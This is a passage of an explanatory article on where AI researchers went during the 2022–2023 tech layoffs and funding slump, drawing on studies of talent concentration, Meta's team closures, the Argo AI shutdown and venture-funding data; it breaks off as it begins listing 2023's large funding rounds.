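# Where AI researchers go when technology funding falls, and what it means for AI progress

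## What would it mean for AI researchers to concentrate or scatter?

Most AI researchers in the United States now work for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching people who published AI papers to US Census job records. In 2001, 48% of them worked in industry and the rest in universities. By 2019, 68% worked in industry.

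Companies pay AI researchers from profits or from money raised from investors, and both can shrink quickly. A *financial shock* is a sudden fall in the money available to firms, through a drop in share prices, credit or venture capital (investment in young private companies in return for a stake). After a shock, some researchers change employer. *Concentration* is a rise in the share of researchers who work for a few firms. *Scattering* is a fall in that share, as researchers spread across more firms or move to universities or other work.

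Whether a funding shock concentrates or scatters researchers depends largely on how their employers cover costs. A *cash-rich incumbent* is an established firm, such as Google's parent Alphabet, that can keep paying researchers and buying computing power without raising new money. An *externally funded lab* is an AI developer that needs new investment to meet its costs, as most AI start-ups do. A shock may concentrate researchers at incumbents by leaving labs short of money while sparing the incumbents, but this depends on several steps, any of which can go the other way.

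### From a financial shock to a new distribution

When funding falls, a start-up that cannot raise its next round cuts staff or closes. Big firms also cut staff if their share price falls and shareholders want lower costs, as many did in 2022–2023. Layoffs at start-ups increase the big firms' share of employed researchers, and layoffs at big firms reduce it, even before anyone finds a new job.

Meanwhile, some employers freeze hiring, which dismisses no one but falls hardest on people who don't yet have a job. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Akcigit and colleagues report that moves from universities to industry dropped significantly around the 2008 financial crisis and then more than recovered, with the yearly share of under-40s leaving academia rising from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in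 2021. So one plausible effect of a shock is that researchers stay where they are.

Those who do move choose among the offers that remain. They may prefer an established employer to a young one because the economy has worsened, a shift economists call a *flight to safety*. They may turn down a good offer because they hold *unvested equity*, shares they will receive only if they stay with their employer for a set time. Sometimes a whole team moves together in an *acqui-hire*, in which one firm takes over another mainly to employ its staff. Some people leave AI research altogether, for other software work or something unrelated.

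A funding shock concentrates researchers only if rich firms are able and willing to hire them and the researchers want to go. For example, an incumbent with plenty of cash won't take in any researchers if it has frozen hiring.

### Frontier researchers and everyone else

The answer also depends on which people we count. A *frontier researcher* is one of the few people who design and direct the training of the most capable AI models. AI workers in general are a far larger group that includes analysts who build sales forecasts and engineers who maintain recommendation systems.

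Estimates of that larger group vary widely with the definition. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) searched US job records from 2010–2023 for AI-related keywords and found about 1.2 million AI workers, roughly 0.2% of the people in its data. The workshop report *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) cites an earlier, narrower count by the Canadian company Element AI, which searched LinkedIn profiles for people with doctorates and the right skills. Element AI found 36,524 worldwide, about a thirtieth of the US figure.

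Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, identified about 2,000 scientists in roughly the top 0.2% of their subfields by citation record, then traced some 22,000 of those scientists' students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States. Among the students in industry, the share working for the largest technology firms rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023, though nearly four in five still worked elsewhere. One cluster of 863 young engineers was far more concentrated, with 81.7% starting at a big technology firm and 81.9% working at one in the latest records. These results are preliminary, and the students include specialists in robotics and information retrieval who may never have worked on large language models.

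Nobody publishes a list of frontier researchers. A handful of companies and labs build the most powerful systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI. The people who work at them know each other. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the frontier as "deeply insular" and notes that Anthropic's founders had spent between two and four years at OpenAI before leaving to set up a rival.

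Frontier researchers have fewer places to go than AI workers at large because they need a lot of *experimental compute*, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to serve customers, and few employers can supply enough of it. After the same shock, thousands of AI workers might therefore spread out into banks, retailers and hospitals while fifty frontier researchers all joined one firm. A count of AI workers would then show scattering, even though the researchers who work on the most capable models had become more concentrated.

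### Earlier maps of researchers' moves

The first attempts to track AI researchers relied on publications, which list their authors' affiliations. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used them to measure flows between universities and industry. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave, particularly for major technology firms. Its data cover 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers, according to the literature inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, built on nearly seven million papers, in which top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than those ten years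 in with average citations.

Publication data can miss researchers' moves because people who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues measured the drop using *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group affected less or not at all. They compared researchers who moved to industry with researchers who moved between universities, and found that those who went to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year. Someone who leaves a university for Google and then Google for a start-up may appear in the publication record only once more, or never again.

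Job records do not have this problem. In the Census data, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for incumbents, meaning firms more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees, rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. This is the best evidence that large, old firms had become more common destinations before any recent downturn. It calls for some caution, because part of the rise could come from a popular employer reaching the 20-year cutoff, as Google did in 2018, counting from its founding.

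### Measuring concentration

The *stock* is the number of researchers a firm employs at a given time, and the *flow* is the number who join it in a year. The two need not move together. A firm with 60 researchers can hire eight of the year's ten recruits and still shrink to 59 if nine of its researchers leave to teach or found companies.

The other distinction is whether the total includes researchers who have left the field. Suppose five firms employ 20 researchers each, and one of them dismisses ten, who then leave the field. The four largest firms now employ 89% of the remaining 90 researchers, up from 80% before the dismissals, but they still employ 80% of the original 100.

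There are two common ways to reduce a distribution to one number. The first, the *sum of squared shares*, squares each firm's share of the researchers and adds the results. Competition authorities call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If five firms have 20 researchers each, each firm's share is 0.2, so the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If one firm has 60 and the other four have 10 each, the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is five in the even case and two and a half in the lopsided one.

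The *Gini coefficient*, better known as a measure of income inequality, can also measure how unequal firms are in size. It is the average gap in size across all possible pairs of firms (including each firm paired with itself, and counting each order separately), divided by twice the mean size. It is 0 when all firms are the same size and close to 1 when one firm out of very many employs nearly all the researchers. In the lopsided case, the average gap is 16 and the mean size is 20, so the Gini is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.40. It matches the other measure here only by coincidence.

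| Researchers at each firm | Sum of squared shares | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 (one firm has closed) | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row matters in a downturn because a Gini coefficient for the remaining employers measures inequality among them but doesn't reflect the loss of an employer. If one of several equal-sized employers closes and its researchers divide evenly among the rest, the sum of squared shares rises while the Gini coefficient stays at zero.

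### AI job moves between firms, 2010–2022

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest picture of movement between companies in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They started with about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs. Each record had a job title, an employer, dates and sometimes a description. They labelled a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms, and linked two publicly traded companies whenever someone left an AI-related job at one for a job at the other. They did this for every year from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

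AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Among firms that received any recruits, the top tenth's share of AI recruits rose from 55.8% to 73.0%, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785. Hiring for other kinds of labour was more concentrated still and hardly changed, with a Gini near 0.885 and a top-tenth share of around 83%, so the gap between the two narrowed.

Li and colleagues also asked whether past recruits attract new ones. They modelled the rate at which a firm attracts new hires as proportional to *k* to the power α, where *k* is the number of people it has already hired. If α is 1, a firm with ten times the past hires attracts ten times as many new ones. For AI workers in the United States, α was 1.046, so such a firm would attract about eleven times as many. For other workers, α was 0.965, or about nine times as many. The advantage in AI hiring is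 small, but it accumulates year after year.

Even so, the leading group of firms kept changing. The researchers ranked firms using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which here gives a firm a high score if it recruits from other high-scoring firms. They called the top tenth the core. On average, 72.6% of core firms in the US AI network were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. In Europe, the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%.

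This turnover may not affect the firms at the top of the core. The US network of 2022 contained 2,255 firms, so its core had more than 200 members. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple held the top five places that year, and could stay there indefinitely while a quarter of the core changed. The turnover may also reflect very few hires. Firms with any AI staff received an average of 1.65 AI recruits a year from other firms in the data, compared with 156 other recruits, so one or two hires could move a company into or out of the core. Small numbers may account for some of the rise in concentration too. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight firms received any recruits, all in equal numbers. That gives a Gini of zero, but eight firms are too few to be good evidence about the labour market.

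Money and recruits tended to arrive together. Firms that jumped up the PageRank rankings between 2013 and 2019 were afterwards worth about 10% more than similar firms that had not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects may attract both investors and researchers. If so, a firm whose prospects collapse should become less attractive to researchers too. But the study covered only rises in the rankings, in years without a crash in AI funding.

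### Why these data cannot settle the matter for frontier researchers

The broad keyword list includes "semiconductor", "fraud detection" and "logistic regression", a standard statistical technique, so a fraud analyst at a bank counts the same as the person who directs the training of Google's largest model. Keywords also match people by mistake. Wang and colleagues, using the same supplier's records, removed 135,550 employees, about 9.5% of their first sample, because "ai" is also a French verb form and "CV" more often means a curriculum vitae than computer vision. Careful cleaning removes such errors, but the list still includes AI workers who are not frontier researchers.

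The bigger problem is that the data cover only publicly traded companies, so they miss several ways researchers might scatter after a shock. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at any time in 2010–2022, so a researcher who left Alphabet for either one does not appear as having moved. The same is true of a researcher who returned to a university. The data also record one form of scattering as AI hiring. Because they label a move by the job a person leaves, an AI engineer who quits the field for an ordinary management job at a listed retailer is counted as an AI recruit for the retailer.

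Another limitation is that Li and colleagues stopped at 2022, because coverage of job changes gets worse after that. This cutoff excludes most of the 2022–2023 downturn and nearly all of the generative AI boom.

More recent sources track the leading labs directly, but they also have gaps. Epoch AI archives job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic daily, but warns that a single listing might lead to ten hires or none. Staff numbers for the two companies are published so irregularly that Epoch AI has to estimate the current ones.

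## Which AI researchers lost their jobs in the 2022–2023 layoffs, and where did they go?

Between November 2022 and January 2023, four of the largest US technology companies announced about 51,000 job cuts: 18,000 at Amazon, 12,000 at Alphabet, 11,000 at Meta and 10,000 at Microsoft (Lev-Ram, 2023, *There are two big topics swirling around Silicon Valley right now*). By mid-February, the tracking site Layoffs.fyi had counted more than 100,000 lost jobs at 344 technology companies since the start of 2023. Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, also made mass layoffs in November 2022.

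Meta cut another 10,000 jobs in 2023 (Barinka, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg tries to reassure employees*). One round in April reportedly affected 4,000 people (Prakash, 2023, *Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of shattering the ‘morale and confidence’*). The first 11,000 cuts were 13% of the workforce, so the cuts over the two years removed roughly a quarter of it.

Most chief executives blamed their own hiring sprees during the pandemic. Meta's chief executive gave the fullest explanation in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (Zuckerberg, 2022). He wrote that he had expected the surge in online shopping to last and had raised investment to match. Instead, online commerce fell back to its earlier trend, the economy weakened, competition increased and Meta lost some of the data it used to target advertisements. Revenue was far lower than he had expected. VentureBeat noted that Meta's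 share price had plummeted after its third-quarter results, a few weeks before the message.

Meta remained a cash-rich incumbent throughout, though. In the same letter, Zuckerberg called its core business "among the most profitable ever built". Meta dismissed people because its costs had outgrown its revenue. People laid off elsewhere could no longer count on Meta for jobs either, because Zuckerberg extended a hiring freeze to the end of March 2023, with a small number of exceptions. He cut recruiters especially hard because he planned to hire fewer people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, by contrast, told staff that the company would keep hiring in "key strategic areas".

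Meta gave the US employees it laid off 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, so someone with three years at the company got about five months' pay. That gave many of them time to choose their next job, although those on work visas had less time.

### How far the companies spared AI

The same executives who announced the cuts promised to spend more on AI. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had shifted resources towards its "AI discovery engine", which recommends posts and videos, and towards advertising and the metaverse. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai pointed to the company's early investments in AI in his letter announcing layoffs. Microsoft confirmed a multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI days after it disclosed its layoffs. Lev-Ram concluded that AI was far less expendable than other work, and noted that OpenAI did not appear in the Layoffs.fyi database.

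There were exceptions. Alphabet's AI subsidiary DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada, and Microsoft's Cloud+AI group lost an unknown number of people. VentureBeat reported that Twitter dismissed its entire ethical AI team, which had worked to make the company's algorithms more transparent and fair. Two months before its mass layoffs, Meta had broken up a similar group, the Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. A Meta representative said that most would move to other roles but that the company could not guarantee jobs for all, according to Fortune (2022).

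Talley and Zhang (2023), in *Which teams at Meta were most affected by the 2022 layoffs?*, analysed layoff notices filed in California for 2,746 employees in Meta's first round. These employees were about a quarter of those laid off worldwide in that round, and were listed under 709 team names. Four of the teams on the paper's list of those that lost the most engineers have "AI" in the name.

| Team | Engineers cut | All staff cut |
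|---|---|---|
| AI Systems and Accelerated Platforms | 14 | 27 |
| AI Research Group | 5 | 11 |
| AI Platform Team Group | 6 | 8 |
| AI Infrastructure Group | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 52 |

These 52 people made up 1.9% of the employees in the notices, which fits the claim that Meta largely protected AI. But the first team in the table lost more engineers than any other team at the company. The figures also don't include how many people worked in each team, so we can't tell whether AI staff lost their jobs at a lower rate than everyone else.

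Team names don't reliably identify AI researchers. Meta cut a whole machine-learning research group called Probability in this round, but no team of that name appears in the list. Its members were presumably listed in the notices under other headings, or worked outside California. Other AI specialists would have worked in teams with names like "Instagram Relevance Group", which lost three people.

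### Meta's Probability group

Meta's Probability team applied machine learning to the company's own programming languages, developer tools and infrastructure. Thomas Ahle, a research scientist who lost his job there, wrote on Twitter the week Meta closed the team that it had 50 members, not counting managers. He said 19 worked on Bayesian modelling, a branch of statistics that updates estimates as evidence arrives, and 17 on AI for designing chips and compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. Another nine worked on ranking and recommendations, and five on making machine learning more efficient.

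They were highly qualified. Georgios Gousios, who had left the group in February 2022, told VentureBeat that he thought more than 60% had PhDs, and that many had decades of experience at places such as Microsoft Research or Bell Labs. But few if any were frontier researchers, and their work was very different from training a large language model. Nantas Nardelli, a scientist at another company, said that their methods suited problems with little or moderate data, where it matters how uncertain an answer is.

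Meta closed Probability to cut costs, which is rather odd because the group existed to save it money. According to Eric Lippert's *A long expected update* (2022), Probability set up small teams to try out recent academic research on other departments' problems. It shut down teams that didn't show results quickly and moved successful ones into whichever division could use them best. Lippert's team built Bean Machine, a programming system for Bayesian statistics. One of the team's models estimated which of two content reviewers was more likely to be right when they disagreed about a post, so that Meta didn't have to pay a third to break the tie. By his account, the team's models were saving millions of dollars a year more than the work cost.

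Lippert and his colleagues had assumed that this would protect them. He later called the assumption naive, because no other team depends on a group whose job is to save it money. This is one person's angry view, but it fits the other closures, since the ethics teams did not build products either. In these layoffs, working on something the employer planned to sell seems to have protected people more than doing AI research did.

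Some members of the group stayed at Meta, although news reports described the whole group as laid off. In *Bean Machine Retrospective, part 1* (2022), Lippert wrote that Meta had fired some of his team, some had moved to other teams at the company, and some had left. Three weeks after the layoffs, most of the team had found new positions, but he did not say how many of these were at Meta.

A few members have left enough of a public record to follow for longer:

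- Erik Meijer, who founded and led Probability, stayed at Meta and worked in the organisation that runs PyTorch, its widely used machine-learning software. He left in March 2024 to build an AI assistant for businesses, having turned down what he called "stellar offers" from leading AI companies, as he told Goldman (2024), in *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues*. He later became vice-president of engineering at Normal Computing, a start-up that makes chips and chip-design software.
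- Ahle is also at Normal Computing, where Ahle gives his post as head of machine learning. The company had about 45 staff when Meijer joined, and raised another $50 million in March 2026, according to Goldman (2026), in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*.
- Emily McMilin, a senior software engineer in the group, now works on AI agents that write code at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, according to the website of McMilin. She may have stayed at Meta throughout or left and come back.
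- Lippert stopped working. He had spent more than 26 years on programming languages and said he was not looking for another job.

Sweta Karlekar may be a fifth person on the list, though she may have left Probability before it closed. She was one of 19 people who announced Bean Machine in December 2021, in *Bean Machine*, by Chen, Shah and colleagues (2021). She worked on Bayesian modelling and generative AI at Meta, then began a PhD at Columbia University, according to The Org's *Sweta Karlekar*.

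People from one group of more than fifty joined start-ups, moved to other teams at the same incumbent, chose not to work, or perhaps returned to university. Laid-off AI researchers therefore don't all go to the same kind of place, but a sample of four or five people is too small to show the proportions. These people are traceable because they keep websites, give interviews or hold senior posts at small companies. Someone who took an ordinary engineering job at Google in January 2023 would be much harder to find, so case histories like these probably miss the moves that would concentrate researchers at incumbents.

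The California notices record who lost a job but not where they went next. Employment records like those Li and colleagues used could identify people's next employers, but that study ended in 2022, just as these layoffs began.

### From Meta to a start-up to a non-profit

Several of Meta's protein researchers, by contrast, stayed together. Their team of about a dozen scientists had trained a language model on proteins instead of text. The model powered ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure 60 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaFold, though less accurately.

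Meta disbanded its protein-folding team in 2023, but accounts differ on when. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* cites a Financial Times report that the researchers had to leave in the spring, during the wider layoffs. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, dates the closure to August, which may be when the news came out.

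Yaniv Shmueli, a former team member, saw the closure as a sign that Meta now preferred commercial projects to scientific ones. Alexander Rives, who had led the team, was not especially surprised. "Meta is not a biotechnology company," he told Goldman. He added that the team had wanted to train much larger models and that a new company was the right place to do it. Rives, at least, might therefore have left soon even if Meta had kept the team.

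Rives and a core group of his former colleagues founded EvolutionaryScale. In June 2024, the company announced that it had raised more than $142 million in seed funding, the first major investment in a start-up. Rives said the sum reflected how much computing power the models needed. Amazon and the venture capital arm of the chipmaker Nvidia were among the investors, so two very large companies had a stake in the researchers' work without employing them.

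Within about three years of Meta dismissing the team, Biohub recruited it from EvolutionaryScale and made Rives head of science. Biohub is a non-profit research organisation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* reports that in 2026 Biohub released ESMFold2, a successor to the program the team had built at Meta.

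The number of researchers counted as scattered by layoffs depends on when the survey is taken. In mid-2024, the protein team would have counted as scattered, because it had moved from one of the world's richest companies to a new start-up. Two years later, it was at a well-funded institution again. Layoffs can scatter researchers for a while, until a richer organisation absorbs them. It is unclear whether EvolutionaryScale was running short of money or Biohub made an attractive offer.

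Observers at the time expected more people who had left for start-ups to end up back at large companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Goldman that start-ups get an opening each time a new technology arrives, but that incumbents often regain control by building rival products or buying the start-ups. Anshumali Shrivastava of Rice University said that people who left big technology companies might one day see a former employer buy their start-up. Meijer added that many founders who fail "boomerang back". None of them estimated how often this happens. The protein team's path was similar, but it went to a non-profit rather than to Meta itself.

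Keeping the protein team together also seems to have kept its research going. The researchers built a new generation of the models they had started at Meta. By contrast, Lippert expected Meta to abandon his last three years of work permanently, and the team that built Bean Machine split up.

### Researchers who left by choice

People also left the big companies without being laid off. In February 2023, Business Insider reported, using data from two outside firms, that OpenAI employed 59 former Google staff and 34 former Meta staff. *Several former Google and Meta employees have joined OpenAI* (Ghura, 2023) repeats the figures. Greg Larkin, who runs one of the two data firms, called the numbers a "wakeup call" for the big companies. He argued that many of their AI experts had been working on side projects with little effect on the main business.

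Very few of these 93 people can have joined OpenAI because of the layoffs. The figure is a stock, in the sense explained earlier, and includes anyone who had ever worked at Google or Meta, in any job and at any time. Alphabet announced its cuts only about a month before the report, which left little time for dismissed staff to start at OpenAI. OpenAI was also far too small to hire more than a small fraction of the 23,000 people that the two companies were cutting. Even if all 93 had lost their jobs in the layoffs, they would have made up only 0.4% of that total.

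Meta's papers on language models provide better evidence. By June 2023, about a third of their authors had left, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. The paper on Llama, the language model Meta released that February, had 14 authors, and six had left or announced that they were leaving. So had eight of the 19 on the paper about OPT, an earlier Meta model. These researchers fit the definition of frontier researchers much better than Probability's statisticians do.

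*Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that some of them lost their jobs and others left for new ones, but it does not give the number in each group. Other reports mainly describe people who quit.

By September 2023, more than half of the 14 Llama authors had left Meta, according to an article in The Information quoted by Slashdot. By 2025 only three remained. Five were at Mistral, a Paris start-up founded by two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* reports where three others went: Eric Hambro to Anthropic, Aurélien Rodriguez to Cohere and Naman Goyal to Thinking Machines Lab. All four labs were externally funded.

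That accounts for 11 of the 14 authors. Meta employed all 11 when they wrote the paper, so the sum of their squared employer shares was 1. With three at Meta, five at Mistral and one at each of the other labs, the sum is 37 ÷ 121, or about 0.31, so by this measure they had dispersed widely.

The calculation is biased, however, because a group of people who all start at one company can only become less concentrated. The same is true of Probability and the protein team. To learn whether frontier researchers as a whole were concentrating or scattering, we would also have to count the people Meta hired to replace those who left and find out where Anthropic and Mistral hired the rest of their staff from. Goldman mentions that by early 2024 Zuckerberg was personally writing to researchers at Google DeepMind to try to recruit them. Anyone who accepted would have moved from one incumbent to another,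 leaving the two companies' combined share unchanged.

### Layoffs, share prices or language models?

Three things could explain the departures from Meta. The layoffs may have driven away even researchers who kept their jobs. A falling share price may have reduced the value of unvested equity, so researchers gave up less money by leaving. Or researchers may have wanted to build language models and found better places to do it.

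Meta's share price is the weakest explanation for the departures. It may have mattered in late 2022, when the shares had slumped, but by the time Digital Planet's *Meta employee morale is low* appeared in 2023, they had more than doubled since the start of the year. Anyone who quit that summer gave up unvested shares worth about twice as much as in January. If the share price had been decisive, departures should have slowed as the shares recovered, but at least two more Llama authors left between June and September.

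The layoffs probably contributed to researchers' departures from Meta. Prakash reported that after the April round, some employees used internal message boards to accuse Zuckerberg of destroying the morale of many high performers. Business Insider, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal's investigation, attributed researchers' departures to burnout or a lack of faith in the company. Layoffs could plausibly cause both, but researchers also had other reasons to lose faith in Meta. Some had found it hard to win support for large language models under Yann LeCun, who led its AI research. According to The Information, many Llama researchers quit after losing patience in a fight over computing power with another Meta team, whose rival model the company eventually dropped.

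That last complaint is a reason to doubt that researchers who need a lot of compute will always prefer an incumbent. Compute for experiments helps researchers only if their employer allocates it to their project. Meta had far more compute than Mistral, but a small team at Meta had to compete with other teams for its share.

The timing of the departures from the Llama team doesn't show whether layoffs or the rush into language models caused them. At least eight of the 11 departures had happened or were underway by September 2023, and no more than three followed over the next year and a half or so. They therefore cluster in the year of the cuts, as they would if layoffs had driven people out. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after Meta's first round of layoffs, so the rush into language models began at almost the same time and could also explain the cluster.

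Every Llama author with a known destination joined or founded a company that builds AI models. If they had mainly wanted to escape Meta's layoffs, a few might have taken safer or quieter jobs elsewhere. Their choices suggest that the appeal of language models drew them away, though specialists tend to stay in their field whatever their reasons for leaving an employer.

Losing his team and the arrival of ChatGPT together pushed Meijer toward generative AI. He told Goldman that the two happened at the same time, and that much of what Probability had struggled to do was suddenly possible. With nobody left to manage, he could switch to generative AI at once, and he was "rather grateful" for the push. When he left Meta in 2024, he said it was probably the best time in the history of technology to start a company.

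He made an exception for people who wanted to train new general-purpose models. They had to join a big technology company, he said, because training cost billions of dollars. He could manage without much computing power because he planned to build on other companies' models. The founders of Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere had already shown that he was overstating the case, but their labs all relied on investors to pay for computing power. The Llama authors could leave a cash-rich company and go on training large models because outside investment in AI kept growing while the rest of the technology industry was cutting back.

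## What happened to researchers when AI start-ups failed in 2022–2023?

Most employees keep their jobs and unvested equity in a layoff like Meta's, but everyone loses both when a start-up closes. The whole team then starts looking for work in the same week, so another company can hire a group that already works well together, along with the managers who know what each member is good at.

Closure also removes the incentive to stay that unvested equity provides. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If a failed start-up has little left to sell, its employees' shares are worth nothing, vested or not. Researchers who see this coming may leave early, so the team at closure doesn't always include all of its original members.

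A failing start-up's backers and customers often get the first chance to hire its staff, because they know the technology and hear about the trouble early. They may also come to own patents and software that are hard to use without the people who created them. If the main backer is a large, established company, it can therefore hire the researchers before anyone else has made an offer.

### Argo AI

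The self-driving company Argo AI is unusually well documented because its backers announced how many of its people they hired. Bryan Salesky, who had helped start Google's self-driving project, and Peter Rander, who had worked on Uber's, founded Argo in Pittsburgh in late 2016. Ford invested $1 billion soon afterwards. In 2020, Volkswagen contributed $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion.

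Argo AI was trying to build fully self-driving cars, and by July 2022 it had more than 2,000 workers. On 26 October, Ford withdrew its support and Volkswagen followed (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). Ford's finance chief said that full self-driving would take more than five years to earn a return, and its chief executive said that it would need billions more in investment. Ford preferred to spend on driver-assistance features it could sell sooner.

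Argo looked for other investors when funding was scarce and found none. In the last quarter of 2022, venture funding for late-stage companies fell to $40 billion, 64% less than a year earlier, according to Crunchbase figures in Fortune (2023). Amazon considered rescuing Argo and could have taken on its whole team, but decided against it when the economy weakened and Amazon began cutting its own costs, as Naughton and Welch (2023) reported in *SoftBank places big bet autonomous trucks will ‘fundamentally change’ supply chains*.

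Argo told its staff at a company-wide meeting that some would get offers from Ford and Volkswagen. It promised severance pay and health insurance to the others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022).

Ford hired the largest group of former Argo employees, about 550, to staff Latitude AI, a subsidiary it created in March 2023. Their fields included machine learning, robotics, mapping and test operations (Ford, 2023). Volkswagen took nearly 100 people and Argo's test hub in Austin, Texas, according to CarSifu's *VW to launch self-driving vehicles in Texas by 2026* (2023). The local radio station WESA (2023) reported that Argo had employed about 2,000 people worldwide, roughly 700 of them in Pittsburgh. The two carmakers therefore hired about a third of its workforce.

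The founders met SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, early in 2023. In September they launched a new company, Stack AV, which develops driverless trucks and had already hired 150 people. SoftBank did not disclose its investment, but a Pittsburgh economic development official told Naughton and Welch that he expected it to be "north of $1 billion". SoftBank had sold its stake in another self-driving company, Cruise, the year before.

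Even if all 150 of Stack AV's staff came from Argo, Ford and Volkswagen together hired more than four times as many. The three companies account for at most 800 people, and there is no public record of where the other 1,200 or so, about 60% of the workforce, went as a group. Some may have joined rivals such as Alphabet's Waymo, and others may have gone to small start-ups or left the field. Companies announce when they hire 550 people at once but not when they hire one engineer, so the known destinations are biased towards concentration in a few companies. The case histories from Meta's Probability group were probably biased the other way.

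The move to Ford also changed less than a count of employers would imply, because Latitude AI has its headquarters in Pittsburgh, as Argo did, and Ford had been paying for much of the team's work since 2017. But the team's goal became much less ambitious, going from a car that needs no driver to a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road on highways. Volkswagen's smaller group kept working on driverless vehicles, but used a driving system from a supplier, Mobileye. Only Stack AV set out to build a fully autonomous system itself, and it had switched from cars to trucks.

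Many of these people were not researchers, and possibly none were frontier researchers in the sense used here. Argo is still a useful case because investors had lost faith in its field. Shares in Aurora, a competitor, fell by about 80% in 2022. Unlike the researchers who left Meta to build language models, Argo's engineers were looking for work when the other companies that wanted their skills were also short of money.

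### Start-ups that were sold

Many AI start-ups are sold rather than closed. There were 311 such exits in 2023, nearly as many as in the record year of 2021, according to data from the research firm CB Insights reported in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year* (2024). A sale can rescue a failing company or reward a successful one, so this figure is not a count of failures. In either case, the team can go to work for the buyer.

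Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* lists three large purchases of AI companies in 2023. The data company Databricks bought MosaicML, which sold tools for generative AI, for $1.3 billion. The vaccine maker BioNTech bought InstaDeep for $680 million, and the information company Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, which made an AI assistant for lawyers, for $650 million. None of the buyers was Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Apple. The sale of a start-up removes an independent employer, but it does not necessarily move the researchers to the firms that already employ the most.

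### Venture funding fell while generative AI funding rose

Start-ups of every kind struggled to raise money in these years. US companies raised 843 rounds of more than $100 million in 2021 and only 269 in 2023, according to PitchBook figures in Fortune (2024). Global venture funding fell from $462 billion in 2022 to $285 billion in 2023, according to Crunchbase figures in Tech Brew (2024). TechNode Global reported that funding in 2023 fell by just over 30% for the youngest start-ups, more than 40% for those at the next stage and 37% for late-stage companies.

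Private investment in AI companies fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $113.0 billion in 2022 and $104.3 billion in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But investment in generative AI, which includes language models and image generators, rose from less than $1 billion in 2019 to roughly $3 billion in 2022 and $25.2 billion in 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
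| All venture funding (Crunchbase) | $462 billion | $285 billion | −38% |
| All private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | $113 billion | $104 billion | −8% |
| Generative AI | about $3 billion | $25 billion | about eightfold |
| All other AI | about $110 billion | about $79 billion | about −28% |

The last row is approximate because it is the difference between figures from two editions of Stanford's index. It suggests that AI companies outside the generative boom, such as those using machine learning to steer cars or inspect crops, did nearly as badly as start-ups in general. The common description of 2023 as a good year for AI start-ups is therefore too broad.

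CB Insights estimated that generative AI received 48% of all AI funding in 2023, up from 8% in 2022. The 2023 share was about a quarter in Stanford's figures, because Stanford's total for AI funding is more than twice that of CB Insights. By either estimate, a small part of the field grew very quickly while most of it shrank.

### The large rounds of 2023

Most of the new money went to a few labs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dominate generative AI funding* (2023) noted in May that these two companies accounted for four of the year's ten largest venture deals in AI. Together with the rounds that Stanford HAI lists for the rest of the year, the main deals were:

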